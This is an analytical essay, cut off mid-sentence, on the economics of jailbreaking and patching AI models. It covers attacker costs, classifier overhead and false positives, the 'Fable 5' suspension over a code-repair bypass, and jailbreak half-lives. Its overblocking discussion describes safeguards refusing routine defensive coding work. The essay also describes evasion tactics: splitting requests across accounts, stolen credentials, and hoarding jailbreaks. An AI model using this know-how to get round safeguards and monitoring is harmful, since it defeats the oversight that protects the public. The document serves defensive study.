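A patch raises the attacker's cost per success. PAIR needed 37.2 queries per success on GPT-4o. It would need about 580 if a patch cut its success rate by 93.6%, and 9,300 if the cut were 99.6%. At two cents a query, the cost per success would rise from 74 cents to about $12 or $186. These estimates assume that the patch reduces every request's chance of success by the same proportion. If it blocks some requests completely and others hardly at all, an attacker who can choose among requests will pay less.

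The patch takes very little computing. Writing 1,000 variants with a small model costs about 65 cents, assuming 1,500 tokens in and 1,000 out for each. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter classifier on 2,000 examples of 1,000 tokens costs another 21 cents. The total is less than a dollar, while finding a universal jailbreak on the weaker flagship models costs $58 or $278. But staff time makes the patch cost more than the jailbreak, since two engineers working for three days at $150 an hour cost $7,200. Timm and colleagues argue that weaknesses a cheap automated search can find are also easy to patch, and a company that runs such a search before release can patch many of them in one round of staff work.

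Peng and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit of rapid response, which is that the company has to notice the attack first. Their experiment assumed that the company could identify harmful answers after sending them. That delay is tolerable when an attacker needs hundreds of exchanges to do damage, because the patch can arrive before the attacker finishes, but not when one answer is enough.

### A day's bill for a large service

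Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day at two cents each. It would take in $20 million a day, more than Anthropic's daily average of $12.6 million in 2025. Suppose also that computing costs half of the service's revenue, and that the classifiers block 0.1% of harmless requests, with each blocked request losing a two-cent sale.

| Daily cost | 1% computing overhead | 20% computing overhead |
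|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $100,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Sales lost to a million false positives | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $120,000 | $2,020,000 |
| Share of revenue | 0.6% | 10.1% |
| Cost per request | 0.012 cents | 0.2 cents |

The cost of a defense is better compared with the company's revenue than with the attacker's spending. A company can absorb 0.6% of revenue without much trouble, while 10% might well persuade it to guard only its most dangerous model, or only a few subjects. An attacker who spends $278 on finding a universal jailbreak pays less than a four-hundredth of what the cheaper system costs in a day, but that ratio is not very informative because the defender's bill depends on total traffic, not on the number of attackers. The bill comes to about an eightieth of a cent per request.

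The two columns differ by about $690 million a year, more than the estimated cost of training Grok 4. At this scale, work on efficient classifiers can therefore pay for itself many times over, even if it stops no additional attacks.

The estimate of two cents per false positive is probably too low. If one block in a thousand leads a customer to cancel a $20 monthly subscription that would have lasted another year, the company loses $240,000 in revenue for each day of blocks, twice the total in the cheaper column. Most blocked requests will be harmless, because attacks are rare. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and the classifiers catch every one, they still block 100 harmless requests for each harmful one.

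Safeguards on the most capable models may also block more than 0.1% of requests. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported only that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the share of requests could be much lower. If the service above sent 1% of its requests to a model at half the price, it would lose $100,000 a day, as much as the classifiers' computing costs in the cheaper column. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to narrow these blocks, and Anthropic has continued to narrow them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally strong.

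### What the defender gains by hosting the model

A company that hosts a model can patch it on its own servers, which protects every user immediately, whereas a maker of ordinary software has to wait for customers to install a patch. Anyone who paid to find the jailbreak, or bought it, then has to find or buy another.

The attacker also has to practise where the defender can see, whereas someone looking for a flaw in a web browser can test many ideas on their own computer without the browser's maker knowing. Attackers can hide their attempts by practising on an open-weight model first, but Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attacks often fail to transfer to other models.

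To use that view, the company has to search an enormous amount of text. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude assess its own conversations. After every answer, the system adds a short instruction, and the model returns the type of harm, if any, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The assessment is cheap because the conversation is already in the model's working memory from the customer's request. At Fable 5.2's prices, rereading 20,000 stored tokens costs 0.4 cents, whereas having another model at the same price read them for the first time costs 16 cents.

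On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another automated system, so they may not account for attacks that evade both. A 1% false-positive rate is far too high for blocking. If 100 million conversations a day included 10,000 harmful ones, the method would flag 7,800 of those and about a million harmless ones. The method is useful for deciding where to look next, and Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

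Once the company has identified an attacker, it can limit the account's requests or close it. FAR.AI's random search on Grok 4.5 tested 1,000 candidates on eight requests in each of five fields, which took at least 40,000 runs, and found 63 universal jailbreaks at $58 each. If the company had closed every account after 50 hostile requests, the search would have needed 800 accounts. At $5 per account, they would have cost $4,000, raising the price of each jailbreak from $58 to about $121. A daily limit would also push attackers to use more accounts. At 100 requests a day, the same search would take one account 400 days, and finishing it in a day would take 400 accounts.

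The added cost then depends on the price of an account. If an identity check raises that price from $5 to $100, the accounts add about $1,270 to the cost of each jailbreak instead of $63. Identity checks can also reduce false positives, because a company can relax its classifiers for people whose profession it has confirmed, as Anthropic does through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

### Many accounts, stolen access and privacy terms

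An attacker can ask about each component of an attack from a different account, so that each conversation might pass as ordinary research. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across sessions and accounts. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time will miss this, however accurate it is. To detect this misuse, the company has to keep records and compare them over days or weeks.

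Stolen credentials undermine account controls more directly. An attacker who uses a business customer's login doesn't pay for tokens or for an identity check, because the customer has already passed one. The calculation above then depends on the black-market price of a stolen login. Closing the account also cuts off the victim, who may run an important service on it, so the company has reason to hesitate. Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

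Identity checks are also slower and cruder than the calculation suggests. In June 2026, when a government order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it had to block all users.

Monitoring across accounts conflicts with the privacy that some customers pay for. Banks, hospitals and law firms often buy access on terms of zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't store their conversations. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of storage for Fable 5 and models of similar ability. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations it already stored, but many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the new terms hard to accept. The safeguard therefore loses the company customers, and measures of computing overhead don't include that loss.

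OpenAI and Anthropic have since looked for ways around the conflict. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI is testing. It is meant to detect patterns of misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrow safety signal while preserving zero retention. In September 2026, after working with more than 100 customers, Anthropic announced an option that lets a business keep the records in its own cloud storage. Automated systems examine a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage.

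Under Anthropic's arrangement, warnings go to the customer's own security staff, and no Anthropic employee reviews them. This works well if someone steals a bank's login, because the bank wants the intruder out and knows what its normal traffic looks like. It offers less protection if the attacker works for the customer or if the security team is slow to read its alerts.

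## The Claude Fable 5 suspension: one patch from report to redeployment

In June 2026 Anthropic fixed a reported weakness in Claude Fable 5 by training a new classifier, without retraining the model. It did this in public because the US government had forced the model off the market. The suspension probably cost Anthropic far more than the classifier did.

### Four days on sale, eighteen days off

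Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive security programme. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Testers, including the US government and AISI, then spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

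| Date (Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the US government about a bypass that Amazon's researchers have found |
| 12 June, about 1 p.m. | Officials phone Anthropic and, by its account, give it 90 minutes to withdraw both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models go offline for all users |
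| 26 June | The government lets a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had also reported the bypass to Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

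In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving access to the models to any foreign person "wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Under US export rules, giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it had to shut everyone out.

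Lutnick said he was concerned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the order, and said the rules didn't require them to.

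### The safety margin and minor bypasses

Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any earlier launch, meaning that it deliberately blocks a wider band of probably harmless requests. A wide margin makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and the dangerous ones score at least 60. A disguise that lowers scores by 20 points brings a request scoring 60 down to 40. That request gets through if the company blocks everything from 55 up, but not if it blocks everything from 30 up. With the lower threshold, the disguise still works on a request scoring 45, but that request is probably harmless, so the jailbreak is minor. The drawback is that the lower threshold also blocks every undisguised request between 30 and 55.

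Real jailbreaks lower some scores more than others. A narrow jailbreak may still get one kind of dangerous request past the classifiers, and the margin no longer helps against a universal one.

Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who runs Luta Security, describes the experiment in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but did repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the repairs.

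Most of this fits Anthropic's description of a minor bypass. Under Anthropic's published categories, fixing simple or known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that other tools can already find is low-risk work that the safety margin often blocks. Anthropic says that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which is harder to classify. Anthropic intends Fable 5 to block the automatic generation of exploits, but a defender may need such code to test a security repair by attempting the attack and checking that it fails.

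### The dispute over the bypass

The administration held that Anthropic had to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, made this case in a post on X, quoted in part in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He argued that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that only Fable's guardrails kept the public from the same abilities, so a way around them was serious by Anthropic's own standards. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that a White House official told Politico the government had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof".

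Anthropic replied that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its later tests, several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws described in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also argued that probably no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It said that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, this would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

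Moussouris denied that the researchers had bypassed a guardrail at all. She argued that defenders need a model that can fix bugs and write tests for the fixes, and that Fable 5 had done what it was meant to do. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports their view that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

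The letter is weaker evidence than the number of signatures suggests. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, and she acknowledged that her colleagues had not. Anthropic had chosen her to read it, though she said it wasn't paying her (The Atlantic, quoted in Willison 2026). Her account of the experiment agrees with Anthropic's on the main points. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a much more alarming account from the other side, reporting that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full cyber abilities of Mythos. Neither that article nor the government's public statements describe a test that would support this claim.

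Anthropic's comparison with weaker models, however, shows only that Fable 5 did nothing special on the flaws in Amazon's report, which were either already public or planted for the experiment. Anthropic didn't test the same technique on code with a subtle, undiscovered flaw that only a Mythos-class model could find. It says its classifiers aim to block that kind of search, but they had just let through a request they were supposed to stop. An official could reasonably want to see the harder test before accepting that the bypass was minor.

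However, the Commerce Department's own review of Fable 5 before the launch had raised no significant concerns, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic also reports that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged the company for hours to cooperate and that export controls were a last resort. People close to Anthropic say it was given a 90-minute deadline with no details of the threat and never refused to fix anything. Even by the administration's account, Anthropic had less than a day. That is enough time to withdraw a model, or perhaps to block a whole subject, but probably not to train a classifier and test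 it properly. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model before it could fix it.

Someone could accept the technical case for Anthropic and still think it should have taken Fable 5 down. The blogger thezvi took this view in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, after concluding that there had been no jailbreak.

### What the new classifier changed

Anthropic reports blocking Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't give the number of trials or say how much the testers varied the requests. The second omission matters more because Peng and colleagues found that their patches stopped known attacks better than altered versions of them.

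Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, so an attacker interested in those flaws loses very little. The patch is more useful if the same technique would also have worked on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find, but nobody has publicly tested whether it would.

The extra false positives also affected ordinary programmers. Before the patch, Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence. Her first claim looks too strong given the 99% figure, but the model did become worse for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so they have to work with whatever Fable 5 allows.

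Anthropic promised to reduce the false positives over the following weeks. Pogorelec reported a 55% drop in blocked requests for Fable 5.2, which suggests progress by November. It is unclear how much of the June increase Anthropic has reversed, because it did not quantify that increase in its June announcement.

### The bill for one repair

Neither Amazon nor Anthropic has published what the episode cost. The estimates below use round numbers for staff and time, so they are accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

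| Entry | What is public | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the bypass | Amazon had it within about two days of the launch | $18,000, if five people spent three days on it |
| Using it | One request, then several manual steps | 24 cents in tokens, plus labour |
| Harm before the repair | Anthropic knew of no harmful result | Unknown, possibly zero |
| New classifier | Ready in about two and a half weeks | $288,000, if 20 people worked on it throughout |
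| Outage | Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days | $2.3 million for each 1% of revenue lost |
| Extra false positives | More blocks in coding and debugging | Unknown, but $500,000 a day if 100,000 developers each lose five minutes |

The first and fourth estimates assume eight-hour days at $150 an hour. The token cost assumes 5,000 tokens of code as input and 5,000 tokens of output at Fable 5.2's prices. Amazon already had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, so its researchers may have developed the method before Fable 5 came out, which would raise the cost of the finding.

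Finding this bypass was cheap compared with looking for a universal one. The testing before the launch found no universal jailbreak, and would have cost $300,000 at the same rate if "thousands" of hours is read cautiously as two thousand. Anthropic had aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive and to keep the cheaper ones narrow, and it read Amazon's report as showing that it had done so. The strategy didn't allow for a government that would treat a narrow jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal.

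Training the classifier probably cost almost nothing in computing. The $11 estimated earlier for a classifier with 8 billion parameters is negligible next to the $288,000. The labour figure could easily be several times too high or too low, because Anthropic hasn't said how many people worked on the patch. It also leaves out the people Anthropic had moved to safeguards before the launch, whose old teams had to work without them.

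The outage estimate uses Anthropic's average revenue in 2025, $12.6 million a day. Revenue has grown since, so each percentage point of lost revenue was probably worth more by June. How many points Anthropic lost is unknown, because its other models stayed available and customers who moved to Opus 4.8 for two weeks kept paying. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) described the order as shortening the period in which Anthropic subsidised its most expensive model. On that view, the company may have saved money in June but lost customers the subsidy was meant to attract.

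Investors' reaction could matter more than lost sales. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion and was preparing to list its shares. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the risk that the government could switch off the company's models at will as a threat to the listing. If that risk lowered the valuation by 0.1%, the loss would be $965 million, more than 3,000 times the estimated labour cost of the classifier. Most of that loss would reflect Anthropic's relations with the government rather than the bypass. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk in March.

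Customers bear most of the cost of the false positives. The estimate of $500,000 a day is based on a rate of $60 an hour for a developer's time. In less than five days, the total would exceed a 1% loss of revenue during the outage, and the false positives would continue until Anthropic improved the classifier. The suspension also left defenders without Mythos 5. Glasswing partners outside the United States were still waiting for it when Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

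### What Anthropic promised the government

On 26 June, when Lutnick let the first organisations use Mythos 5 again, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models. Four days later Anthropic set out its commitments in more detail:

- Before releasing a model that advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
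- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and hand over the new safeguards for independent testing. The government will also see its reports on misuse before publication.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

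Anthropic also announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, along with the reporting programme and the draft severity scale it was developing with other companies.

These promises add a running cost to the one-off cost of the patch, though Anthropic hasn't said how many staff or how much computing they involve. Some formalise work Anthropic was already doing, since it had cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years. The second promise is the most relevant to what happened in June. The government learned of the bypass from Amazon and heard Anthropic's assessment only on the day it issued the order. If Anthropic had sent officials its own analysis with the first report, they would at least have had the comparison with weaker models before deciding.

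The commitments don't rule out another suspension. In the same letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change", according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. Kessler told the House committee in July that other AI companies now know the government has tools to limit the distribution of their models if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release.

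## When patching after the fact pays

Fable 5 was offline while Anthropic prepared its patch. Normally a company keeps the model online, so attackers can keep using a jailbreak until the company patches it. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much attackers can gain in the meantime.

### The break-even point

As before, *D* is the discovery cost and *u* the cost per use. Let *v* be what each use is worth to the attacker, and *n* the number of uses they expect before the company blocks the jailbreak. The search pays if

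*n*(*v* − *u*) > *D*

*Failure got cheap*, an essay on the economics of AI and hacking, quotes a similar formula from Carlini and colleagues for software exploits: profit per exploit times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. The value *v* should include only what the attacker gains from the jailbreak compared with their other options. If an open-weight model writes scam emails almost as well, *v* is close to zero, even if the fraud earns a lot.

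For the company, suppose a patch costs *P* to make and prevents harm worth *k* a day for *L* days, while its extra false positives cost *g* a day. The patch pays if

*kL* > *P* + *gL*

This requires *k* to be larger than *g*, and *L* to be larger than *P*/(*k* − *g*).

### A fraudster, a hobbyist and a group seeking a weapon

The gains in this table are invented for illustration. Each successful answer costs the attacker 2.7 cents, as in the earlier example of a universal jailbreak.

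| Attacker | Assumed gain | Most they would pay to find a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | 10 cents per answer, for 10,000 answers before the repair | $730 |
| Hobbyist | $300 in enjoyment and reputation, plus 20 answers worth 5 cents each | About $300 |
| Group seeking a weapon | One extra percentage point of chance at something it values at $10 million | $100,000 |

A higher price can deter the fraudster. If the jailbreak costs $278, FAR.AI's average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fraudster makes a profit of $452. If it costs $14,200, the fraudster loses nearly $13,500. Faster repair can also deter the fraudster, because a $278 jailbreak loses money if the company blocks it within about 3,800 answers.

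A patch hardly affects the hobbyist, who has already had the $300 of enjoyment and loses at most 46 cents' worth of answers. A higher discovery cost affects the hobbyist only if it must be paid in money, because a hobbyist may enjoy the six hours of searching that would cost a company $900 in wages. The larger danger is that the hobbyist posts the jailbreak online, which reduces the fraudster's *D* to zero.

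Neither price nor speed is likely to stop the group seeking a weapon. It would pay seven times the $14,200 that FAR.AI's cheap search couldn't get past, and it might collect the few hundred answers it needs in a day. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) describes a similar limit in software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had long aimed to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with "functionally unlimited budgets" could afford them, and even those attackers wouldn't use them casually. One such buyer is the exploit broker Crowdfense, which pays up to $7 million for a full set of exploits against an iPhone, according to *Failure got cheap*.

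But such a group also faces obstacles other than money. It may have no one who can spend six productive hours on a jailbreak, and hiring someone creates a witness. Its failed attempts may also alert the company. A high price may therefore still deter a small, unskilled group, but a company can't rely on price where one success would be catastrophic.

Suppose the fraudster gets 1,000 answers a day and each costs victims 50 cents, or $500 a day in total. A patch that costs $7,200, the earlier estimate for staff time, pays if it prevents just over two weeks of this fraud. If the patch also blocks one extra harmless request in 100,000 on a service that handles a billion a day, the company loses $200 a day in sales at two cents per request, and the patch has to prevent 24 days of fraud. At one extra block in 10,000, the lost sales cost $2,000 a day, more than the fraud does, so the patch never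 pays. The company would then do better to leave the jailbreak alone until it has a narrower classifier, or to close the fraudster's accounts.

If a jailbreak could help a group build a weapon, even a tiny chance of an attack justifies a patch. A one-in-100,000 chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage is an expected loss of $100,000. But the company has to patch the jailbreak before the group gets answers from the model, so it needs to find the jailbreak itself or hear of it from someone who means no harm.

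These sums also depend on how soon the attacker can find another jailbreak. If that takes an afternoon and $58, the patch prevents only an afternoon's fraud, while its false positives continue. Patching is much more valuable if each repair makes the next jailbreak harder to find.

### Rescorla's argument about software flaws

Software engineers have disagreed about this for more than twenty years. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), Eric Rescorla asked whether finding and publishing flaws reduced break-ins. Publication normally came with a fix, but users installed fixes slowly, and attackers used the announcement to break into unpatched machines. If the finder said nothing, attackers could exploit the flaw only if they found it themselves.

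Let *O* be the harm that follows once a flaw is public, *S* the extra harm if attackers exploit it secretly first, and *p* the chance that an attacker rediscovers a flaw that its finder keeps quiet about. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

*p*(*S* + *O*) > *O*

*p* has to be above 50% if secret exploitation does as much harm as public exploitation, and above 91% if it does a tenth as much.

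Rescorla estimated *p* from how quickly flaws run out. If a program contains few flaws, two people searching it will often find the same one, and discoveries should become rarer as the supply shrinks. In four operating systems from 1996 to 2000, Rescorla found no clear decline. Grouping flaws by the year they entered the software showed a clear decline for only one year out of four. The reading most favourable to publication, which ignored known biases in the data, gave flaws a half-life of about 2.5 years.

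Even then, publication was barely worthwhile. Even if attackers will eventually find every flaw, keeping quiet postpones the harm, and people generally prefer a later loss to the same loss now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the postponed harm counts for 89% as much as immediate harm, so publication is the better choice only if secret exploitation makes the total harm at least 12% worse. At a rate of 12%, the total would have to be at least 52% worse.

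### The replies

The argument drew objections almost at once. Thor Lancelot Simon wrote on a cryptographers' mailing list that different people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla agreed that nobody had studied rediscovery enough. Ozment looked for cases in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). Of 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder between 2002 and 2004, at least 14 (7.7%) had two or more independent finders before the patch came out. Microsoft usually took less than three months to release a patch, so at that pace more than a quarter of flaws would be rediscovered within a year. In a recent review, *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) give a much lower estimate of 5.7% a year for flaws that their finders keep private. Much of the difference may come from the software, since many people were searching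 Microsoft's products for flaws.

Better data also showed some depletion of flaws. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced 140 flaws through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually focused on security. Reports of flaws in the original code declined over seven and a half years, though the median flaw there survived at least 2.6 years. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study to 22 years in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that OpenBSD and Firefox both became more secure, but that new code wasn't necessarily safer than old code.

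Other critics thought Rescorla had measured the wrong thing. In a message that Rescorla answered, Ariel Waissbein argued that the benefit comes when engineers learn from individual flaws how to remove a whole class of them. Whelan (2004), in a reply on the Bugtraq mailing list, compared Rescorla's argument to that of a sailor in a leaking ship who stops bailing because the water level hasn't fallen. The comparison is fair if attackers find the same flaws as defenders, but patching does little good if attackers mostly find different ones.

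AI has made the search for software flaws far cheaper. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, found a flaw in OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, in about 1,000 runs that cost under $20,000 in total. Decades of audits had evidently not found every flaw, but anyone with a similar model can now find such flaws too, which raises *p* and strengthens the case for fixing them. After repairing 271 flaws that the same model found in Firefox, Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can now find them all. Lbath and colleagues still consider the question open. The number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026, which is consistent both with undiscovered flaws running out fast and with there being very many of them.

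### Do jailbreaks run out?

A patch to a hosted model reaches every user at once, and the company needn't announce what it fixed. *O* is therefore close to zero, and most of Rescorla's objection to publishing fixes doesn't apply. Rescorla allowed for this exception in a footnote, saying that finding flaws may be worthwhile if vendors can fix them without disclosing them. Repairs to phones take much longer to arrive. *Aftershock* (2026) found a median delay of 21.5 days between a repair to the Linux kernel and its arrival in Android's monthly kernel versions, and of 181 days before it reached Google's Pixel phones, though the Pixel figure comes from only eight cases. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) argues that AI favours defenders provided they can get patches to users quickly.

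Patching a jailbreak that only the company knows about is then worthwhile if *p* times the harm exceeds the cost of the patch. With a $7,200 patch and no false positives, the harm has to exceed about $126,000 if the chance of rediscovery is 5.7%, or about $27,000 if it is 27%. Nobody has measured this chance for jailbreaks. It is probably high for jailbreaks that combine public techniques, since attackers can collect the same techniques, and low for those based on a specialist's new idea.

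There may be too many jailbreaks for a company to block one by one. In a random sample of FAR.AI's 100 million combinations, 6.3% were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5. If that rate holds for the full set, there are more than six million. Even Claude Fable 5 could have around 300,000, because finding none in a sample of 1,000 doesn't rule out a rate of 0.3%. Blocking any one of them would leave attackers with almost as many as before.

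But many of the combinations work for the same reason. When Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on variants of a single attack, it also blocked most unseen variants. So the company needs to fix every underlying weakness rather than block every combination, and nobody has counted those weaknesses. On the best-defended subjects, AISI's specialists needed hours to find a jailbreak in late 2025, compared with minutes six months earlier, which suggests that the easy weaknesses do run out. But AISI has found a jailbreak for every system it has tested, so its results don't suggest that all weaknesses do.

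A new model can also introduce new vulnerabilities. In OpenBSD, at least 61% of the code was unchanged after seven and a half years, so old repairs remained useful, but a new pre-training run replaces every weight in a model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how much difference that makes. They took 75 small models, which differed in their training data or only in the random seed of the pre-training run, and made two safety-trained versions of each, using the same examples in a different order. They then sent each of the 150 versions more than 3,200 jailbreak prompts, repeating each prompt 20 times.

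Two models from the same pre-training run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.81 for models trained on the same data with a different seed. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a pre-training run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. An attacker's best jailbreak may therefore no longer be the best one when a company trains a new model, but a varied collection remains mostly effective. The tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another run.

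These models had a billion parameters and no classifiers around them, so the percentages may not hold for a flagship model. The result is still a reason to put patches in a separate classifier that reads the text, since the company can keep that classifier when it replaces the model.

### How long jailbreaks keep working

No one has published a half-life for jailbreaks, and the indirect evidence is mixed. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 known methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally worked less often on newer models in the same family. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) tested an attack in May 2026 and again on GPT-5.6 Sol, after disclosure and further model updates, and found it much weaker but still sometimes successful. An update can also make a model more vulnerable. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks succeeded 2.72%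 of the time on Fable 5 and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1.

Attackers' methods seem to change slowly enough for classifiers to keep up. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it weekly on its own classifications, without new human labels, held the miss rate to about 0.3%, with one false positive per 1,000 harmless requests.

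Self-training works only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones, because a detector that misses an entirely new jailbreak will label it harmless and then train on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that combines a suspected jailbreak with questions known to be harmful and checks whether a model answers. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall, more than the first detector, but caught some unfamiliar ones that the first let through. The researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector or adapt to it, which favors the defender.

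Repair times are just as poorly documented. Anthropic took about two and a half weeks to produce its Fable 5 patch, under unusual pressure. For ordinary software, Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change so far in the time from report to fix. People who find a software flaw commonly give the maker 90 days before publishing the details. Classifiers should take less time than that to patch, but Piet and colleagues note that a model's safety training often lags months behind the latest attacks.

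All these times are counted from when the company learns of the jailbreak, which attackers can delay. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreaks shared online, found that they typically reached websites 23 days after appearing on Reddit or Discord. One family of jailbreaks took 109 days to reach websites and 142 to reach Reddit, apparently because its users asked one another not to post it publicly, to avoid detection.

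A jailbreak's half-life therefore depends on what its owner does with it. If several independent causes can end it, with half-lives *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, the overall half-life *h* follows from

1/*h* = 1/*h*₁ + 1/*h*₂ + …

Rediscovery at 5.7% a year gives a half-life of nearly 12 years. Suppose model updates alone would give a half-life of one year, and detection through heavy use alone would give one month. An unused jailbreak would then have a half-life of about 11 months, and a heavily used one about four weeks.

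### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

An attacker whose jailbreak lasts longer when unused may prefer to wait for a more capable model. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* (2026) sets out this choice as a small model. If the half-life is *h* months, the chance that the jailbreak still works after *d* months is 2^(−*d*/*h*). Model capability doubles every *t* months, and each doubling is assumed to add one unit to the value of misuse. Using the jailbreak now is worth 1 unit, so waiting is worth

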